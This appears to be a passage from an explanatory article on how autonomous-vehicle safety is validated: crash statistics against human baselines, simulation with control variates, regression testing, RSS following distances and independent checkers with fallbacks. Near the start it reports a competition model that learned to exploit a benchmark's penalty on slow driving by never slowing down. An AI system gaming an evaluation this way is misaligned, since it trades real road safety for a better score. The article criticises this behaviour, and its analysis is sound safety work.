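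Models and their developers also adapt to a simulator's quirks. The *Lao Siji* team found that when its model's plan demanded more braking than the car could deliver, AlpaSim's controller steered instead and spun the car around. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes. The team added a layer of software that avoids such plans, which is perfectly reasonable in a competition but may do nothing for a real car. Its training also taught the model to speed up where it had been too slow, and never to slow down, partly because the benchmark penalises slow driving. The other cars replay their recorded movements, so hesitation costs points and rarely prevents anything. On a real road, it might prevent a crash. (The model does still brake for cars ahead, using a part of openpilot that the team kept. Without it, the number of zero scores rose from about 35 to 103.)

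Open testing tools could also help attackers look for situations in which a system fails, which is a reason to fix known failures quickly.

A less visible problem is that a driver and a simulator can share blind spots when they are related models. NVIDIA turned OmniDreams, originally a video generator, into a driving model that collided in 4.2% of scenes, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, and had about a fifth of the parameters. This risk applies to that driver when OmniDreams is also the simulator, and it might apply to Waymo's related models. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a weaker link, in which the simulator can take its description of a scene from Wayve's own driving model. Anything that the driving model fails to represent could then be missing from its test.

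NVIDIA's driver also ranked first in NuRec, which reconstructs recorded scenes and doesn't depend on what OmniDreams has learned. This is decent evidence that the driver isn't merely exploiting its own simulator. But NuRec can't reveal a hazard that is also missing from the recordings, so a team that builds its driver and simulator from the same base model needs to take test hazards from another source, such as accident reports, and check that each one appears in the generated video.

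## Calculating how much evidence is enough

To decide whether a car is ready for release, a developer needs both an estimate of its crash rate, such as 3 crashes per 10,000 drives, and an acceptance criterion. The criterion might be 95% confidence that the car has fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. Changing almost any part of that criterion, such as the confidence level or the severity of the crashes counted, can change the decision.

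### Which harm, and compared with whom

A developer can get an answer sooner by measuring a common harm than a rare one. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the city streets where its robotaxis operate have 3.77 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, but only 0.21 with a serious injury or death. However, a car that avoids many minor crashes but causes a few more severe ones could pass a test based on all injuries, so a criterion needs separate limits for severe harm.

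Passengers care about the risk per trip, but most published crash rates are per mile, which can make a car that takes detours look safer than it is. If a robotaxi has 10% fewer crashes per mile than a human driver but takes routes that are 20% longer, it has 8% more crashes per trip (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

Where the cars drive matters at least as much. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi with a rate of 3 would have 55% fewer injury crashes per mile than San Francisco's drivers but 54% more than Phoenix's. Waymo therefore uses local crash records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

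Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can reverse a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. When two cars collide, the police record one crash and two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable figure is 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be doing better than human drivers, but would look worse if it were compared with the 1.9.

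Human crash records also omit crashes that nobody reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The hardest choice is which human drivers to compare the system against. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that it also includes very old vehicles. Vehicle age seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage. In a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

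The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A criterion should therefore specify the year of its human data.

### What Waymo's virtual human driver is for

Many people would want a robotaxi to match a sober, attentive driver rather than the average one. Public records aren't enough to calculate that driver's crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo simulates such a driver instead.

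Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict, and mainly predicts when that driver would react. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver (Waymo, 2026). ReD estimates what other road users will do and updates those estimates as the situation develops. It then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict, which models of last-second reactions can't do.

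Testers can put ReD and the driving software into the same simulated conflict, such as a car pulling out of a side street. If ReD stops in time and the software doesn't, the software has failed to match a careful driver, even if many real drivers would have crashed too. If both crash, the collision may have been unavoidable from that starting point, and testers should look at what happened earlier. ReD needs no human annotators, so a team could run this test on thousands of scenarios.

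This comparison can't replace a crash rate. Suppose the software crashes in 10% of conflicts and ReD in 20%, but the software gets into three times as many conflicts per mile. The software would then crash 50% more often per mile than ReD.

ReD is itself a model that somebody has to validate. The research behind it appeared in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of its seven authors work at Waymo, which has an obvious interest in how strict the standard is. Waymo lets outside researchers use the code for non-commercial work, so they can check whether the virtual driver is as careful as Waymo believes.

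### How far a car must drive without a failure

Suppose a car has a probability λ of a failure in any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. For 95% confidence, a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit should have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the test by luck:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

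The required distance is about three divided by the target rate. For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

They also calculated the distance for two harder tasks, in which failures do occur. The rates are national figures for 2013.

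| Human rate per 100 million miles | No failures, to show the car's rate is no higher | To measure a rate of this size to within 20% | To show that a car is better, if it is truly 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million miles | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

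The last column assumes an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. Its numbers are much larger because a car only slightly better than people fails nearly as often as they do, and it takes a lot of driving to tell the two rates apart.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum because they assume no deaths. A car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing. After one death, the required distance grows to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 578 million. The team has to decide in advance how many deaths it will allow, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it simply keeps driving until the results look good.

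Fleets have grown much larger since 2016. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026, according to the company's *From the road* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles take 69 weeks, but 11 billion would take about 53 years. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so the failure-free distance for those crashes is 14 million miles, which would take less than four weeks.

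All of this evidence comes from driving without a human at the wheel, so it comes too late to support a first release. Before that, a safety driver takes over when something goes wrong, and engineers have to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. They usually need a simulator for this, so they again have to establish whether the simulator is right.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

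By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals below are calculated from these crash counts using a Poisson model, the usual one for rare events, and treat the human crash rate as exact.

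| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Treating the human rate as exact barely changes the intervals, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities and nearly all the random error comes from Waymo's small number of crashes. The intervals don't include errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes, but an error like that would have to be huge to explain an 82% reduction. This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has had a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

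The results for individual cities need more care. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, which gives a 100% reduction in each city. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have about ten in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. The Los Angeles result is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but an average human driver would have a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over Waymo's distance in Atlanta.

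The size of the benefit also differs by crash type. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). It had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment instead of 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said on Waymo's blog that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons, and that the consistency between cities supports its conclusions. Quartz (2026) reports two reservations from analysts: the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. Both are fair. The comparison covers surface streets with little or no snow, so it can't support claims about motorways or winter driving. It also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although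 people crash more often late at night.

The reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is about the same as the reduction in crashes that injure people. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so the drop in injury crashes probably isn't just because robotaxis sometimes drive empty and have fewer people to injure.

The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo instead cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a set of human drivers' crashes can't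 include any that only a robotaxi would cause.

### How simulation can save road tests

A method called control variates combines a few road tests with many simulations and corrects for the simulator's average error. A team could use it, for example, to estimate how close its car typically gets to other vehicles at junctions.

1. The car drives through 100 randomly chosen junctions. The average smallest gap to another vehicle is 10.0 metres.
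2. The team simulates the same 100 drives and gets an average of 11.0 metres. The simulator apparently makes gaps too large.
3. It simulates 10,000 further drives and gets an average of 10.4 metres.
4. According to the simulator, the 100 road tests were easier than usual, by 0.6 metres. The team therefore lowers its road result by 0.6 times a factor β. With β = 0.9, the estimate is 10.0 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 9.46 metres.

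If the simulator adds a metre to every gap, the extra metre appears in both simulated averages and cancels out. The simulator only has to predict which drives have larger gaps.

In general, the team has n road tests with matching simulations and N further simulations. Let σ² be the variance of the road result from one drive to the next, and ρ the correlation between the road result and the simulated result of the same drive. The best β is the covariance of the two results divided by the variance of the simulated one, times N/(n + N). The variance of the estimate is then

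(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

Without simulation, the variance would be σ²/n. When N is much larger than n, N/(n + N) is close to 1, and the variance with simulation is about (1 − ρ²)σ²/n.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left with many simulations | Road tests needed to match 1,000 without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 360 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 98 |

A bad simulator therefore saves little real-world testing, however often the team runs it. With ρ = 0.5, even a billion simulations leave 75% of the variance. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods because abundant simulation doesn't bring proportional gains when real data are scarce.

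This ρ is the correlation across different situations for a single driving model. The correlation of 0.88 Xiaomi reported is across different versions of its model, so it can't go into the formula. A simulator could rank six versions perfectly and still not predict at which junctions any of them will fail.

### What the method achieved with cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to real driving at NVIDIA, using 138 recorded intersection drives with matching simulations and 781 further simulations. This reduced the variance of the estimate for the closest distance to another vehicle by 83%. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have required 807 real drives.

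That is a large reduction, but the conditions were very favourable. The simulator reconstructed the recorded scenes, the same driving software ran in both, and the correlation for this measure was 0.995. Unlike a crash, distance to the nearest vehicle can also be measured on every drive.

The same researchers tested how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed and direction. The correlation was only 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired tests would then give as much evidence as 200 unpaired ones. However, training the small model took another 50 pairs, so the net saving was about five tests. The approach saves more if the team can train that model on data it already has.

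*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a related method on a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 real trials and a correlation of 0.72, simulation saved just over 25% of the real trials. It saved about 20% when the correlation was 0.59, and none when it was close to zero.

At 0.72, the formula predicts a saving of almost half. The actual saving was smaller, partly because Badithela and colleagues didn't tune β and partly because they used wider intervals that remain valid for small samples. They argue that the wider intervals are necessary. Control variates need an estimate of the variance, and with few real tests that estimate can be too low, which makes the interval too narrow. In their experiments, the intervals from control variates contained the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.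 A safety team should therefore treat the formula's saving as an upper limit.

Matching each real trial with a simulation can be difficult, because someone has to measure where everything was. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) matches robot-arm trials by reconstructing the scene in 3D. *X4Val* (2026) does not need matched trials. It trains a network on 5,000 simulated and 100 real block-stacking trials, and uses the network's predictions to reduce the variance of the estimated real success rate.

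### Why rare crashes save the least

A drive either ends in a crash or doesn't, so the correlation ρ depends on how often the simulated car crashes on the same drives as the real one. Suppose both crash once per 1,000 drives. If half the real crashes also occur in the matching simulations, ρ is about 0.5 and simulation removes 25% of the variance. If only one in ten do, ρ is about 0.1 and simulation removes 1%. Crashes often depend on a few centimetres or a tenth of a second, so the overlap is quite likely to be low.

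A worse problem is that the team may never see a crash in its paired tests. With 500 road tests and an average of one crash per 1,000 drives, there is a 61% chance of seeing none. All the road results are then zero, and the usual calculation wrongly gives a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty. The failure-free formula supports only the conclusion that the rate is probably below 3 in 500.

Teams can therefore sensibly use control variates to measure frequent warning signs, such as late braking or small gaps, with fewer road tests, but they need separate evidence of how these signs relate to crashes. Luo and colleagues also point out that their method estimates an average and assumes that the tests are a random sample of ordinary driving. A team that deliberately picks difficult scenes has to weight them before applying the formula.

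### When old miles count for new software

A company that updates its software every month will never drive 275 million miles with a single version. Waymo combines all its versions in its statistics because, it says, smaller portions of data would have less statistical power. The combined statistics are a reasonable way to measure how the service as a whole has affected road safety, but they are weak evidence about next month's version. Waymo says it decides on new releases through a separate process.

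Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. Human drivers would have had about ten crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. If one version stayed in use for a whole quarter, its miles could therefore be enough to show that it has fewer serious crashes than people, but not that it has fewer deaths.

Miles driven by an old version count as evidence for a new version to the extent that the two drive in the same way. With hand-written software, engineers can sometimes show that a change to the parking code can't affect motorway driving. Retraining a foundation model can change its behaviour in any situation, so engineers have to measure how much it changed.

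They can do this by running both versions on recordings of old drives and noting where their plans differ enough to matter. Suppose the plans differ this much once every 1,000 miles, and the team wants to rule out an increase of more than 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. A million miles contains 1,000 such moments, so at most 0.1 in 1,000, or one in 10,000, may lead to an additional injury crash. By the rule of three, the team needs 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 of these moments without an additional injury crash.

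Finding 30,000 such moments takes 30 million miles of recordings, but the team can use existing ones. It then only has to simulate those moments in closed loop, not the whole distance. This works only if the simulator is accurate in those moments and the recordings resemble future driving. Small differences below the threshold can also add up.

Luo and colleagues suggest using logs from an earlier version, instead of simulations, as the control variate. If the old and new versions tend to do well and badly in the same situations, their results are highly correlated and the new version needs fewer road tests.

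### What regression tests can show

A regression test runs the new version on scenarios that earlier versions faced, especially ones they failed. It can show that a known fault hasn't come back, but, like a search for crashes, it can't give a crash rate.

Regression tests are good at comparing two versions because both run on the same scenarios. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scenarios, the new version passes 15 that the old one failed and fails 5 that the old one passed. If neither version were better, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably better on this set. But nobody should release it if it hits pedestrians in the 5 new failures and the 15 failures it fixed were all cases of stopping too far from the kerb.

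### Why passing the same test again proves less

Suppose a team draws 300 scenarios at random from ordinary traffic and its model fails 6 of them, or 2%. The team fixes those 6 cases and reruns the test. The model now passes all 300, and the failure-free formula appears to show a failure rate below 1%. But if each failure had its own cause, the fixes help with only 6 of a very large number of situations, and the failure rate in new traffic is still close to 2%.

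The formula assumes that the scenarios had no influence on the model. Once engineers have used a scenario to fix or train the model, or to choose between versions, passing it is no longer independent evidence. The team should keep that scenario for regression tests and draw new ones to estimate the failure rate. Someone outside the development team should hold the new scenarios and report only the overall result until the release decision.

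Testing many versions raises the risk of a false pass, even if each version gets new scenarios. If a team tests 20 versions that are exactly at the unsafe limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, the team can allow each version only a 0.25% chance. The failure-free distance then becomes ln(400)/λ, or about six divided by the target rate, which is twice the distance for a single version tested at 5%. To show a death rate below the 2013 human rate, each version would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death.

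## Adding an independent check and a safe stop

No developer can drive 550 million miles with each new software version, so some dangerous faults will be unknown at release. A second, simpler system in the car can limit the harm they do. It checks every path the driving model proposes, and if a path fails the check, it takes over and tries to bring the car to a safe stop.

### Why some failures stay unknown

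Broken parts and software bugs cause only a minority of disengagements, the moments in test drives when a supervised car stops driving itself. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that attributed 14% of disengagements to such faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, the weaknesses that ISO 21448 covers. The standard's cycle of testing and improvement can easily leave gaps. For example, Hanselaar and colleagues mention a paper on better pedestrian detection whose first figure shows a half-hidden pedestrian that the improved system missed.

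More testing helps only slowly, because there are so many kinds of rare situation. If there are 10,000 kinds and a car meets each one once in 10 million miles on average, it will meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. But a test fleet that drives a million miles will see fewer than 10% of the kinds.

During tests, a safety driver can notice when the car's software misinterprets a scene. A driverless car needs another way to check the software's output, and a second copy of the same software won't work because it would make the same mistake. Hanselaar and colleagues therefore call for at least two systems that work differently. If the systems disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

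### How the check works during a drive

Designs vary, but a typical one repeats the following loop several times per second.

1. The driving model proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker works out where other road users could be during that time, preferably from its own sensors.
3. It tests the path against physical limits and traffic rules. For example, it checks that the path stays on the road, keeps a safe distance from other vehicles and doesn't demand more grip than the tyres have.
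4. If the path passes, the car follows it.
5. If the path fails, the checker asks for a new one or hands control to a fallback, such as a simple program that brakes in the lane.

The checker can be simpler than the driving model because it only has to recognise an unacceptable path, which is easier than finding a good one. It also needs no access to the model's internals, unlike the guidance that Cercola and colleagues added to Alpamayo's path generator. In their tests, Alpamayo planned paths through stationary vehicles. A checker that knew where those vehicles were could have rejected the paths.

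*SafetyNet* (2021) added a fallback layer around a learned planner, which reduced collisions in simulation by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. However, passive behaviour rose by 29.5% because the car drove more conservatively. The layer mostly intervened when the planned path went off the road surface, touched the predicted position of another road user or left too small a gap.

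### A rule in full: the safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns a driver's duty of care into rules that a computer can check. One of these rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The rear car has to leave enough room for a bad case in which the front car brakes hard and the rear car accelerates until it responds. The minimum gap is

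d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·a_min) − v_f² / (2·a_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car accelerates by at most a_accel, and afterwards it brakes by at least a_min. The front car brakes by at most a_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

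For a worked example, let both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a_accel of 2 m/s², a_min of 4 m/s² and a_max of 8 m/s². These values are illustrative. The gap is then 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 23 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 25 m |
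| Response takes 1 second | 34 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 35 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², for example on ice | 51 m |

If the gap becomes too small, for instance because the front car slows down, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a_accel during the response time. It must then brake at a rate of at least a_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

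The formula sets the minimum safe gap so that the rear car has just enough room to stop in time. Starting the required response when the gap reaches that minimum therefore prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap stops being safe, which completes the proof. The calculation takes little computing power because the checker can treat each road user separately and apply the strictest limit.

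Assuming a larger a_max for the front car is safer but makes the driving more timid. If the rear car had to assume that the front car could stop instantly, it would have to leave its full stopping distance behind every moving vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

The guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, a car following 23 metres behind and braking at 4 m/s² hits it at about 35 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the following car about 2 metres short, so the fallback should brake harder than the minimum when necessary. RSS also can't stop another driver from hitting the car. It is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway may have no way to avoid one.

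The bigger weakness in the guarantee is perception. As Hanselaar and colleagues point out, a path is safe only with respect to the objects the system has observed. If neither system detects the lorry, the checker can't apply the formula to it. If the checker overestimates the distance to the lorry by 5 metres, it will approve a gap that is 5 metres too small.

### What Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye have built

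Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as independent of the main driving system and "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a proposed path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It is itself an AI system rather than a plain list of rules, and it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. This may help it judge unusual scenes, but it also gives Waymo a second learned system to validate. The description doesn't cover how much training data the layer shares with the driver or how often it rejects a path, and outsiders would need both to judge how much protection it adds.

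NVIDIA (2025) describes a design for its Halos safety system in which an end-to-end foundation model and a conventional stack with separate perception, prediction and planning run side by side, each producing a plan from the sensor data. Safety guardrails and signals of anomalies or uncertainty help determine whether the car follows the end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

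Ksenia Se, who rode in a Mercedes with NVIDIA's software for the newsletter *Turing Post*, relays an example from NVIDIA. At a red light, the end-to-end model may find a gap in traffic large enough for a right turn. If a sign forbids turning right on red, the conventional stack blocks the turn. The car Se rode in has a human driver who remains responsible, so it is a much easier case than a robotaxi.

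Mobileye combines three systems. A primary system makes a prediction, such as where the lane is, a guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and a fallback supplies another prediction if the guardian rejects the first. Mobileye uses this design because a majority vote doesn't work for every decision. A vote among three systems can settle whether to brake, but there is no majority if each system places the lane in a different position.

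The arrangement gives a wrong answer only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the combined error is about 3ε², or 3 in a million for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. This result depends almost entirely on independence. If the guardian also fails in one in ten of the primary's failures, both are wrong together in 1 of 10,000 cases, more than 30 times as often. Mobileye addressed this risk earlier in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), with a plan for two completely separate self-driving systems.

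### The argument for trusting a single model

Waymo and NVIDIA both accept much of the case for end-to-end learning, but neither relies on a single unchecked model. In a conventional stack, perception reduces the scene to a list of objects before the planner sees it. According to Se, this can discard information too early, and rare situations that cross module boundaries are hard to handle well. Waymo argues for a few large models on related grounds, saying that data should determine what matters in a scene instead of "brittle human priors".

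This argument could be extended to the checker itself, since a checker with a simplified view of the scene can overrule a model that has interpreted it more accurately. For example, if a police officer waves the car through a red light, a rule-based checker that accounts only for the light would block the correct action. Adding the officer to its rules solves this case, but every exception makes the checker more complicated and harder to verify. Tesla, whose design comes closest to a single network, avoids some of this conflict.

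The objection is a good reason to limit the checker to a few rules that rarely have exceptions, such as not driving into a solid object, but a weaker reason to have no checker. Alpamayo-1.5 had the camera images and still drove into stopped cars, so having more information doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. A developer could settle much of the disagreement by counting, in testing, how often its checker prevents a crash and how often it blocks a good manoeuvre.

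### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car can also check whether the scene resembles anything in the model's training data. One method is to record the model's internal numbers for many ordinary scenes and measure how far the numbers for a new scene are from them. Another is to run several different models and check whether they disagree. If the scene is too unfamiliar, the car slows down or switches to a fallback.

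*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) applies this idea to an aircraft that uses camera images to stay on the runway while taxiing. In two examples, the original controller steered the aircraft off the runway. One fallback slowed the aircraft whenever the detector predicted a failure, and another version steered by GPS instead. The detector and fallback reduced the control system's rate from 33 to 25 cycles per second, adding about 10 milliseconds to each cycle. This extra time has to be included in the reaction delay.

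False alarms are a serious problem in a car because the detector checks so many images. At ten images per second, it checks 36,000 an hour, so if it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring half a second of consecutive flags, but at 50 km/h the car travels another 7 metres in that time.

Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose it raises only one false alarm an hour, a dangerous unfamiliar scene occurs once in 1,000 hours, and the detector catches 90% of these scenes. In 1,000 hours, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones. If the car made an emergency stop each time, the detector would probably do more harm than good. A gentler response, such as slowing gradually and leaving a larger gap, makes false alarms tolerable.

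The detector also measures how unfamiliar a scene is, which is only partly related to how dangerous it is. It may flag a harmless lorry because of a strange paint job, yet raise no alarm about an ordinary stopped car, which can be fatal if the model doesn't brake.

The driving model's own confidence is weak evidence of safety, although using it seems simpler than adding an independent check. A classifier with only the classes "car", "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" has to divide 100% between them, so if the camera shows an overturned trailer, it can easily give "empty road" 95%. Comparing several paths from the same model has a similar weakness, because the paths can agree with each other and still all hit the trailer.

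*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), written by the founder of a company called STATE16, defines a silent failure as one in which a system keeps running but acts on a wrong picture of the world. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks its view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the checker should reject the movement, however confident the model is. More generally, Or suggests that an action should pass only if it is safe in every situation compatible with the sensor evidence. If the car's distance estimate could be wrong by 3 metres, the checker should assume that the obstacle is 3 metres closer.

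### Shared blind spots and bad rules

The simplest checkers use the driving model's own picture of the scene, so they can catch bad plans but not missed objects. Giving the checker its own perception helps, though two AI systems trained on the same recordings may both miss the same unusual trailer. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes having several AI perception models vote, with a fallback path that uses simpler, non-AI algorithms. The fallback probably recognises fewer kinds of object, but it doesn't inherit mistakes from the training data. Both paths still need working sensors, and mud on a shared camera can affect both.

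Checks can also fail because a sensible rule doesn't fit the scene. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the checker forbids crossing a solid line, the car stays stuck behind it. Stopping is safer than crashing, but a stopped car can block an ambulance, and other drivers may take risks to get around it.

### Injuries from hard braking

In August 2026, TechCrunch published a review of workplace injury data from test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Sudden braking and swerving led to at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains (Richman, 2026, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*). A company that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking (BGR, 2026, *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*). Some of the braking had no clear reason, and Zoox drivers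 described abrupt stops for debris that wasn't there.

These reports don't establish that a separate checker caused the stops, since the main driving system can also detect an object that doesn't exist. The clearest example of a harmful fallback is what Zoox drivers call a "nogo" event, in which an internal problem shuts down the entire automated system and the car stops suddenly. A Zoox employee said this causes extremely abrupt braking even at high speed. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. The first point is fair. One Waymo car had to brake for children in its path, although its test driver needed 175 days off work afterward.

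Needless braking also endangers the people behind. Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h, and the human driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² for an object that doesn't exist, the driver behind needs a gap of about 18 metres to avoid a collision. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of 3 metres is enough. When the evidence is uncertain, a checker can therefore reduce the danger a lot by braking gently at first, and braking hard only if a second sensor confirms the object or time is running out.

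Adding sensors doesn't automatically help. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that if any one of three sensors can trigger braking, unnecessary braking becomes about three times as likely. Requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but the car would miss objects that only one sensor can detect.

Hanselaar and colleagues describe another design that avoids sudden interventions by restricting the planner to space that both perception systems classify as free. If one system detects an object that isn't there, the car plans a path around it early, so it doesn't need to brake hard at the last moment. But this design couples the two systems, which can make their failures less independent.

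### When stopping is dangerous

Braking in the lane is an acceptable fallback at low speed on a quiet street, but not in the fast lane of a motorway, on a railway crossing or in a tunnel. A car that loses its main driving system there has to keep driving for a while, so the fallback must be able to detect the road, steer and find a place to stop. It also needs its own computer and power supply, or the fault that stopped the main system may stop the fallback too. BGR reports that Waymo's cars have backup computing and braking systems for this purpose. NVIDIA's planned design for driverless cars has two main computers, according to Se.

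Hanselaar and colleagues' Safety Shell goes further by giving the car several driving systems that check each other. If one proposes a dangerous path, the car can switch to another that can continue the journey, and it makes an emergency stop only as a last resort. In their simulations, this design was at least as safe as the others and kept the car driving more of the time. However, the developer has to build and validate more than one complete driving system.

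A declared domain should therefore include only places where the fallback works. If the fallback can only brake in its lane, the developer shouldn't let the car onto a motorway, even if the driving model handles motorways well.

### Testing the checker by injecting faults

Testers should first test the checker alone, on paths for which they know the right answer. With the RSS values above, it should reject a 22-metre gap at 50 km/h and accept a 24-metre gap. The test set needs plenty of good but unusual paths, such as one that crosses a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, because otherwise a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

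Then testers connect the checker to the driving model and cause faults on purpose, first in simulation and then on a closed track.

| Injected fault | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Remove a stopped car from the driving model's input only | The checker rejects the path early enough for the car to stop |
| Remove the same car from both systems' inputs | Probably a crash, which shows what the design can't protect against |
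| Add a non-existent object to the checker's input | The car slows gently until other evidence settles the matter |
| Freeze the camera image for one second | The checker notices that the data are old and doesn't approve new paths from them |
| Shut down the main computer in a middle lane | The fallback keeps control and reaches a safe place to stop |

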